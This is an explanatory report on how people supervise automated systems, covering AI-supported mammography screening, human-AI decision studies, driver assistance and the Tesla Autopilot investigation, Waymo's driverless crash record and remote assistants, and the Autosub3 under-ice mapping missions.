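In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published their trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The table also includes detection rates that Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

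| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The procedure with AI also cut the number of readings by 44%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the final results under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases". The heading refers to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be chance. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and their estimate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore supports the claim that one radiologist with this software can do the work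 of two on most scans without missing many more cancers. The gain in sensitivity is some evidence that screening with AI misses fewer cancers, but it is weaker evidence than the headline suggests.

MASAI didn't show that its radiologists were free of automation bias, although these results seem to conflict with the laboratory experiments. Lång and colleagues designed the procedure to exploit that bias. They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms and high scores to make them less likely to miss cancers.

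In the 2023 analysis of the first 80,000 women, the researchers argued that the bias did no apparent harm, because false alarms were equally common in both groups. But false alarms are only one of the two errors. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software gave the scan a low score, the mistake appears later as an interval cancer, so the 2026 results are the better test. Those results are reassuring about the procedure as a whole, but they don't show the radiologists' catch rate, the share of the software's errors that they noticed and corrected in time. In the earlier analysis, radiologists did find six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, but nobody knows how many they would have found without seeing the scores.

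The trial has other limits. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* includes an expert's warning that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Sánchez notes that it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis is a real possibility because, in the 2023 analysis, screening with AI found 60 cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the other group, and some cancers of this kind never become dangerous. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening.

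### One product, two roles

MASAI's software only advises on whether to call a woman back, because a radiologist makes that decision. But it determines how many radiologists read her scan. People chose the rule that a score of 10 means two readers, and the software applied it to each woman without anyone approving the result. In the 2023 analysis, it sent 92% of the scans to a single reader. In the OECD's terms, the software has no action autonomy over callbacks and high action autonomy over the number of readers.

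Any radiologist could refer a difficult scan to a meeting of two colleagues, even if the software had assigned it to a single reader. But a reader does this only after noticing something doubtful, and a second reader is useful mainly for catching what the first one misses.

A software update can change who gets a second reader even if the hospital's rule stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared a newer version of an AI model with version 1.7, the one used in MASAI. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score was about 45% for both versions. The update looks like an improvement, but a hospital that sees the product only as an adviser might install it without checking whose scans would now get one reader instead of two.

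*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the scan went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Because the AI couldn't influence the radiologists' first reading, this arrangement guards better against automation bias than MASAI's, but it gives up MASAI's savings in labour.

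### The content recommender as a hard case

A content recommender also allocates attention, and it seems to meet most of the conditions for advice, but its users lack independent information. They have time to consider a suggestion, can judge whether a video interests them, and can scroll past it without penalty. But they see only the few items the software selected, not the thousands it left out, so they can't tell whether the selection was a good one. In MASAI, by contrast, a human still read even the scans with the lowest scores. Users can get information another way by searching for a topic or following particular people, but only about things they already know to look for.

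The freedom to ignore a recommendation protects only the person who ignores it. Suppose the software puts a video at the top of ten million screens and 3% of people play it. Each of the 300,000 viewers chose to watch, but neither they nor anyone at the platform chose how large the audience would be. If the software had put a different video at the top, that one would probably have had the large audience.

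Newspaper editors have a similar power over what people read, but an editor looks at the front page before it goes out and can answer for it. A platform shows each user a different page, so no editor could look at them all. Its engineers watch overall statistics and can correct a bad pattern after it appears, but they don't review the individual selections.

Whether a recommender counts as advisory should therefore depend on the harm in question. It is advisory when the harm is a wasted evening, since the user could have turned the suggestion down, but not when the harm is the spread of a false rumour. The people harmed by the rumour may never have used the platform, and the users who scrolled past it couldn't stop it from reaching everyone else.

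### When people and AI do better together

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision is clearly appealing if the person and the tool together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI.

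They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average results divided by how much individual results typically vary, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means one group did better by half a standard deviation. People working with AI outperformed people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

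The most important factor was whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, with a *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which one research team used the same design for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

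Combinations underperformed on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (−0.27) but not on those that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (0.19, though the gain could be chance). This gives some reason to expect more from drafts than from scores. The person and the software can each do the parts of a draft they are good at, but when they both score the same case, one judgment has to be overruled if they disagree.

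The experiments are not enough to justify removing people wherever the AI is better. Organisations would first have to measure how the person and the AI each perform alone, and many never do. MASAI had no group of women whose scans only the software read, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. The experiments also measured only what researchers chose, such as accuracy, and a person may be there for other reasons, including to answer for the decision.

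Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analyzed experiments with generative AI from 420 papers that hardly overlapped with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The close match with their earlier analysis makes a serious error in the main result less likely, but the finer details deserve more caution.

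Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance. MASAI did something similar on a large scale, with the software sorting the scans and the radiologists making the diagnoses.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 results are too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. A typical participant did 30 trials in one session and never found out which answers were right. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same studies and found that explanations from the AI were associated with worse joint results when people got no feedback (−0.31) and apparently with better ones when they did (0.30).

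A plausible reason explanations so often disappoint is that they make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people need to see outcomes before they can tell good explanations from bad ones. But only 10 of the 74 papers included any feedback, the positive figure could still be due to chance, and none of the studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and not others.

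Feedback is also scarce in real advisory work. A radiologist may wait two years to learn of a missed tumour, and a lender who turns down an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

### Overseeing a discriminatory tool

Recommendations in lending and hiring can be accurate on average and still discriminate. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether human overseers correct such recommendations. The researchers, most of them from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

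The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. They used the results to train two kinds of AI, a "generic" version that took gender and nationality into account and a "fair" version that did not. The generic version strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times, with help from the generic AI, the fair AI or neither. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well. The researchers told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

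The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

Yet they didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always doing what the AI recommended. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias. But the discriminatory recommendations still changed who got the job or the loan, even though participants often overruled the AI. An employer could therefore be wrong to conclude that oversight is working because its staff often overrule the software.

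Only a few euros were at stake for the applicants, and a manager who could face a discrimination claim might take more care. But the follow-up interviews suggest that the workplace could also make matters worse. The 13 professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and didn't express a willingness to challenge its guidelines. When their view of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company's interests first. They had the authority to disagree with the software, but in practice they would use that authority only as far as they thought their employer wanted.

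They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, and monitoring decision outcomes instead of relying on individual judgment.

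Monitoring matters because automation bias is very hard to detect in a single case. Gaudeul and colleagues detected the AI's influence by comparing hundreds of people who had different kinds of help. A rejected applicant has only one decision as evidence, and the manager who made it can honestly say that they considered the file and agreed with the software. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that people often disagree about what an unbiased outcome would have been, which makes it hard to prove that the software biased the manager. It concludes that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable form of proof.

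## Supervision in driver-assistance systems and driverless cars

A doctor can take an extra minute to consider a screening tool's advice, because nothing happens to the patient until someone acts. A driver-assistance system is already acting, so if it makes a mistake, the car keeps moving while the driver works out what to do.

Suppose a lorry has broken down in the lane ahead and the system doesn't detect it. To correct the mistake, the driver must notice the lorry, understand that the car isn't slowing for it, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and take over by pressing the pedal or turning the wheel. A driver who is looking at a phone hasn't started on the first of these steps, whereas someone driving manually is usually watching the road already, with hands and feet in position.

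At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a car travels 90 metres during a three-second takeover, before it begins to slow. It needs about another 56 metres to stop, assuming that hard braking on a dry road slows it by 8 metres a second every second. The table applies these figures to a driver who could first have seen the lorry from 150 metres away, five seconds before impact.

| Time to take over | Distance used | Distance left for braking | Result |
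|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 m | 120 m | Stops 64 m short |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 60 m | Stops 4 m short |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | 30 m | Hits the lorry at about 74 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | 0 m | Hits the lorry at 108 km/h |

A driver who takes four seconds to react, rather than three, can turn a near miss into a serious crash. Average reaction times are a poor guide to safety because the slowest responses cause most of the harm.

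### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people struggle to supervise machines that rarely fail. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that engineers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks the engineers don't know how to automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

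Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Bainbridge pointed out that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be inexperienced. Yet a takeover demands more skill than ordinary work, because it usually happens when something unusual is wrong. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

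Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act suddenly must decide with very little information.

Watching closely the whole time would solve this, but Bainbridge thought people couldn't do it. She cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to force them to pay attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

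Cars differ from chemical plants in ways that both weaken and strengthen Bainbridge's argument. Many people who use driver assistance still do some of their own driving, so they probably lose skill more slowly than plant operators do, and a road is less monotonous than a control panel. But drivers have much less time to react. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown workable if the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. The undetected lorry is a failure that develops within seconds, and driver assistance relies on the driver to respond to it.

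The 2014 analysis of 18 experiments behind the lumberjack effect measured part of what Bainbridge described. It ranked the systems in each experiment by how much they automated, then used Kendall's tau to check whether people's results followed the same order. This correlation is +1 if two rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Outcome | Correlation with more automation |
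|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 |
| Subjective workload | −0.24 |
| Performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task manually | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

Chance could explain the workload figure. The lumberjack effect was much stronger in six experiments that compared aids for understanding a situation with aids that also helped choose or carry out an action. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Driver assistance goes well beyond helping the driver understand a situation, because it does the steering itself.

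These figures measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much worse people became, so they can't be converted into extra seconds of takeover time. The doubts Jamieson and Skraaning raised about complex workplaces also apply to traffic, so the laboratory results need checking against real crashes.

### Three arrangements and one hard case

A driver-assistance system (SAE level 2) leaves all four steps of a takeover to the driver. It may give no warning, because it can fail without detecting the failure.

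In conditional automation, or level 3, the system watches the road, so the driver may look away until it requests a takeover. If the request comes ten seconds before the car reaches a problem, the driver has 300 metres at motorway speed. Ten seconds is plenty of time to press a pedal, but a driver who has been reading must also work out what the other traffic is doing. If the system doesn't recognise the problem, it makes no request, and the driver may not be looking at the road.

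In a driverless service, or level 4, the vehicle handles all four steps and must be able to stop safely by itself. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Stopping safely is easier for a taxi on a quiet street than for an aircraft, but it is harder on a fast road, where a car stopped in a live lane becomes a hazard.

Suppose two cars have the same sensors and software and behave identically on the same road, but the manufacturer tells one driver to watch and lets the other read a book. Someone following the cars could not tell which driver had been told to watch. Either the software is good enough for the second driver to read, in which case the first driver's duty seems pointless, or it isn't, and the second driver is in danger.

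If two cars ordinarily behave alike, the manufacturer needs some other reason to require the first car's driver to watch the road while letting the second car's driver look away. It might have tested the second car more thoroughly, or approved it only for a road on which the software had proved reliable. A system that fails once in 10,000 trips and one that fails once in 10 million will both probably complete a hundred trips without trouble, so permission to look away requires evidence about failures that most drivers never see. The duty to watch can also affect who is liable after a crash, but it protects people only if the first driver actually watches, and uneventful trips give both drivers the same reason to stop watching.

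### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, studied what happens when drivers stop watching. According to its *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot on 13 August 2021 because of crashes involving emergency responders. Autopilot is a level 2 system that combines automatic steering with speed control.

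NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use. The investigators set aside 377 of them because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged. In 211 of the others, the front of the car struck a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes.

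For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could work out when an attentive driver would first have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

More than half of these drivers had at least five seconds. At 30 metres a second, that is enough to stop for a stationary lorry after a three-second takeover. A driver with only two seconds couldn't stop in time, but could take over after one second and brake for the last 30 metres. The car would then hit the lorry at 74 kilometres an hour instead of 108, with less than half the energy. NHTSA also said that in the fastest events, timely action could have made the crash less severe without preventing it.

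Most drivers seem to have failed at the first step. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

Other drivers may have been paying some attention but misunderstood which functions the car was performing. In 111 crashes, the driver appeared to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the speed control stayed on, and the car then drifted out of its lane. This could happen if the driver turned the wheel hard enough to override the system. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

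Driver inattention doesn't explain every Autopilot crash that NHTSA investigated. In another 145 crashes, the car lost traction, for example on a wet road, and generally left its lane almost immediately, so even an attentive driver would have had little time to react.

NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design for much of the drivers' inattention. It called Tesla an outlier because Autopilot combined a weak check on driver engagement with permissive operating conditions. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering and turned its steering off if they persisted. The competing systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" suggested that the driver wasn't in control. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and concludes that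 the gap led to foreseeable misuse.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot and accepted that the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but, as Quartz reported, immediately opened another into whether the software fix worked. Cars with the fix had been in crashes, and NHTSA's preliminary tests had raised concerns.

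The investigation is strong evidence of how supervision failed, but it can't show how often. Tesla received data mainly on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that police record. NHTSA's files also leave out cases where a driver corrected a mistake and avoided a crash. The files therefore can't show what share of Autopilot's mistakes drivers caught, or that Autopilot was more dangerous than manual driving.

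### Checking that the driver is watching

Driver monitoring is supposed to detect inattention before it causes a crash. A system may check for hands on the wheel or use a camera to follow the driver's eyes. According to NHTSA, drivers crashed while meeting the monitoring criteria Tesla used before the recall. Similarly, Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs without noticing the numbers. A camera gives better evidence of attention than a hand on the wheel, but it can't show whether a driver looking at the road realises that the automatic steering is off.

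Researchers still disagree about how much supervised automation changes drivers' attention. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled earlier studies to try to resolve their conflicting results. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. Even an agreed average wouldn't settle the safety question, because a single long glance away at the wrong moment can cause a crash.

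Supervision is also less useful against some kinds of error. Tesla drivers complained that their cars slowed suddenly at higher speeds with nothing ahead in the lane. The driver can respond only after the car has begun to brake, and the person in the car behind can't supervise the system at all. NHTSA closed its preliminary investigation into these complaints, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" in its *PE22002 Close Resume*, but added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

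### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so its crash record doesn't depend on an occupant's attention. Waymo compares that record with the crashes of human drivers. The comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
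|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo takes the data on its own crashes from the reports it must file under federal rules. For the human benchmark, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human figure for crashes with any injury, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police.

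Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be roughly 74% lower. The published benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to eliminate the difference.

The benefit varied a lot by city and type of crash. Waymo's injury rate stayed between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, while the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was 71% below the benchmark in Phoenix and 90% below it in San Francisco, mainly because the human figures differed. Injuries from crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than the benchmark, but injuries from rear-end crashes were only 48% less frequent. A taxi can do little to prevent some rear-end crashes, since the driver behind may be the one who fails to stop.

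Waymo produced the analysis, chose the benchmark and supplied the mileage, so the results aren't independent, although its peer-reviewed methods and published data make them more credible. Quartz (2026) reports another limit raised by outside analysts, that the vehicles travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the results can't be compared directly with those for driver assistance, which people often use at freeway speeds.

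The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted people. In other research, Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day either, although crash rates tend to be higher late at night. Beating the average driver still benefits the people who share the road with these taxis, but it doesn't prove that the taxis would beat an attentive driver, or that an attentive supervisor couldn't make them safer.

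Deaths alone are too rare for a firm comparison. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on the roads. At that rate, human drivers would cause only three or four deaths over Waymo's whole distance. Even when serious injuries are counted together with deaths, Waymo has had only about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. That difference is far too large to be chance, but a few more serious crashes would noticeably change the percentage. Waymo also classifies a crash as "unknown" and leaves it out of this category if it can't obtain the police report in time.

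Waymo called the data "unequivocal" in September 2026 and announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. It estimated that number by subtracting the injury crashes its taxis had from the number it expected human drivers to have. The estimate is reasonable if the benchmark for human drivers is right.

### The people behind driverless cars

Companies with driverless fleets still employ people to help the vehicles remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that gave over 400,000 rides a week. Even without breaks, the assistants could spend less than two minutes on each ride on average, so if Waymo's figures are right, they can't be driving most of the cars.

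These assistants don't watch the road either. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, and the next available person answers. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies in February 2026, describes tasks that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving while it waits for an answer, and can reject the suggestion. Remote assistance therefore reverses the roles of an advisory tool, because the person advises and the machine decides.

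Remote assistance also avoids the worst of the monitoring problem Bainbridge described, since nobody has to watch an uneventful road for hours. But the assistant starts with no awareness of the situation, like a level 3 driver who has been reading. This is less dangerous when the vehicle can wait or stop safely. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe if no one answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. These safeguards still depend on the vehicle detecting that it has a problem.

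The limits on what assistants may do vary by company:

- Aurora's assistants can give information or advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate.
- May Mobility's assistants can suggest or approve driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but the vehicle's software must also accept them.
- Waymo has a tool with which specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour. In February 2026, it said that it had never used the tool outside training.
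- Tesla lets assistants drive a car directly as a last resort. They can take control only at 2 miles an hour or less, and the maximum speed is then 10.

Tesla's assistants can drive the cars, though they rarely do. Other companies' assistants are closer to advisers, though a May Mobility assistant who approves a manoeuvre is in the loop for that decision.

A remote assistant's advice can still cause a car to do something dangerous. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), based on the companies' replies, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Software can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is much less able to check an assistant's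 answer about something it could not determine confidently itself, so the ability to reject advice gives the least protection in those cases.

Markey's office also criticises Waymo for employing about half its assistants in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. It objects to the longer signal delay, typically 250 milliseconds one way compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. The extra tenth of a second would matter a great deal for steering but matters much less for advice, because a complete answer already takes several seconds. Knowledge of the traffic rules where the cars drive seems the more serious concern, since assistants need it to answer questions about things like school buses.

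Driverless taxi services also need people other than remote assistants. Waymo's most senior response team deals with collisions, speaks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. If a Tesla taxi gets stuck and remote control doesn't work, an employee or emergency responder may have to go and move it. "No driver" therefore means that nobody in the car has to drive, but other people are still available to deal with situations the software can't resolve.

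None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles receive help. Waymo argued that the number of requests is not very informative, because its software resolves the vast majority before a person answers. That is a good reason not to judge the cars by requests alone, but Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the driving plan, which would exclude the requests Waymo considers irrelevant. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the assistants as a "small army of human overseers", but without these figures outsiders can't tell how much the vehicles depend on them.

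## Supervision of seafloor mapping vehicles

A driverless taxi can usually reach a remote assistant within seconds, because radio links cover most of a city. A robot mapping the seabed often can't reach anyone. How closely people can supervise a marine robot depends mainly on its communication link, and the three common types have very different ones:

- A remotely operated vehicle hangs from a ship on a cable that carries power and commands down and live video up. Pilots steer it throughout the dive.
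- An autonomous underwater vehicle runs on batteries without a cable. While it is submerged, it can exchange only short messages with a ship, by sound.
- An uncrewed surface vessel stays on top of the water, so people on shore can monitor and redirect it by satellite.

An uncrewed vessel can still be closely supervised. *Surveys, Offshore Energy Inspections Leverage Autonomous Technology* (Laursen, 2026) describes a 24-metre uncrewed vessel that carries its own remotely operated vehicle and can work at depths of up to 3,000 metres. Operators can control both machines from shore, and they can supervise the dive much more closely than scientists on a research ship can supervise an untethered vehicle directly below them.

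### Why water limits supervision

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A signal falls to about 37% of its strength over roughly 250/√*f* metres, where *f* is its frequency in hertz. At 1 megahertz, that distance is 25 centimetres, and after 2.5 metres less than a ten-thousandth of the signal's strength remains. Very low frequencies reach deeper, but they carry very little data and need enormous transmitters.

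Sound travels for kilometres under water, but at only 1,500 metres a second. A message from a ship takes three seconds to reach a vehicle 4,500 metres below, and the reply takes another three. A vehicle moving at 1.8 metres a second travels about 11 metres in that time. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to go to the Moon and back. That shorter delay first prompted engineers to propose supervisory control, which Sheridan and Verplank applied to undersea robots in 1978.

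Eleven metres is often a tolerable distance for a vehicle cruising 100 metres above the seabed. The low data rate is a bigger problem. At 5,000 bits a second, a respectable rate for an acoustic link over several kilometres, a one-megabyte photograph takes about 27 minutes to send, and the vehicle travels almost three kilometres in that time. People on the ship can receive the vehicle's position, depth and battery level, and send back a brief order such as "abort", but they can't see what it is approaching. They lose contact entirely if the vehicle moves out of acoustic range or behind an obstacle.

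Scientists accept this loss of supervision because sonar gives more detail from close up. From 4,500 metres above the seabed, a sonar beam one degree wide covers a patch about 79 metres across, but from 100 metres the patch is less than 2 metres across.

### A mission under Pine Island Glacier

*Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes a mapping campaign with about as little supervision as possible. Britain's National Oceanography Centre designed and operated Autosub3, an untethered vehicle 6.7 metres long. In January 2009, the centre's engineers took it to Antarctica to map the underside of the Pine Island Glacier and the seabed beneath it. Scientists also wanted to know how warm water was reaching the glacier and melting it.

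The table shows how people and software typically share the work on a mission like this.

| Stage | What people fix beforehand | What the software decides | What people can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Aim, route and acceptable risk | Nothing | Everything |
| Launch and test | Length of the test and what to check | How to dive and steer | They can recall, repair or cancel |
| Navigation | Waypoints and height above the seabed | Where the vehicle is and how to correct its course | The route, while the vehicle is in range; nothing far under ice |
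| Obstacle avoidance | Safe distances and permitted manoeuvres | Whether something is in the way and when to turn | Almost nothing, because messages are too slow |
| Faults | Which faults end the mission and how the vehicle responds | Whether such a fault has occurred | They can order an abort, if the vehicle is in range |
| Recovery | A meeting point in open water | How to get there | Where the ship waits or searches |
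| Data checking | Standards of accuracy | Automatic corrections, in some software | They can reject data or repeat the survey |

The planners chose waypoints using ships' depth soundings and radar measurements of the ice's thickness. No ship could sound the seabed beneath the glacier, so the planners assumed it was fairly flat.

The team tested the vehicle in open water for two hours, then retrieved and checked the data before sending it under the ice. Its first run under the ice covered 101 kilometres in about 18 hours, including 60 kilometres beneath the ice. It completed two more runs of similar length before mission 431, which was planned to reach twice as far under the ice.

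Navigation is harder under water because GPS relies on radio signals, which don't travel far through water. The vehicle starts from a known position and estimates its location from its speed and heading, using sonar to measure its movement relative to the seabed or the ice. Small errors accumulate, so a heading error of a tenth of a degree, for example, would put it 96 metres off course after 55 kilometres. In open water, it could surface for a GPS fix, or a ship could locate it by sound and send a correction, but neither was possible deep under the glacier.

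On mission 431, the vehicle had instructions to travel 60 kilometres under the ice, 100 metres above the seabed. It would turn back at that distance, or earlier if it had to avoid a collision. After 55 kilometres, collision avoidance failed and the vehicle hit the ice. The software registered an emergency and ended the run. Despite damage to its nose and sensor fittings, the vehicle returned to the meeting point on its own after a journey of 183 kilometres.

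The right emergency response depends on the surroundings. In open water, a vehicle with a serious fault can stop its motor and float to the surface, where people can find it. Under an ice shelf, the same response would trap it against the ice. On an earlier mission in open water, a network fault made Autosub3 abort to the surface. Experts later assessed this fault, and the more pessimistic of them put the chance of losing the vehicle at 84% if the fault happened under an ice shelf. Driverless taxis have a milder version of this problem on fast roads.

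The data from mission 431 showed a ridge about 300 metres high on a seabed that had been thought flat. The scientists asked for two more missions to survey it and changed the rules for one of them. On that mission, the vehicle would stay away from where the glacier meets the seabed and turn back early if the gap between ice and seabed became too narrow. The centre's director approved the plan after a new risk assessment. The engineers repaired the vehicle and tested it over 27 kilometres, and it completed both missions.

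People could not influence the vehicle while it was deep under the ice, but between missions they repaired it, chose a new route and decided whether to risk it again.

### Fixed rules, adaptation and machine learning

The rule about the narrow gap combined pre-programmed behaviour with limited adaptation. People wrote both the condition and the response, and the vehicle's measurements determined when it turned. Nobody could have predicted from a map where it would turn, because the mission's purpose was to produce that map.

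A more adaptive vehicle could change its plan in ways its operators hadn't specified step by step. For instance, it might recognise an unusual object in its sonar data and plan a new path to inspect it from several angles. People would still have chosen what counted as interesting, but they wouldn't know beforehand where the vehicle would go.

A vehicle can follow waypoints or obey a turn-back rule without machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. Surveyors more often use machine learning after a mission, to sort photographs of the seabed or pick out objects in sonar images. Some vehicles also run recognition software during the dive. Mistakes matter more during a dive if the software controls the route, because a vehicle that fails to recognise an object may pass over it and never collect close-up images. When software on shore misses an object, an analyst can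 still find it in the recording.

### Estimating the risk of losing a vehicle

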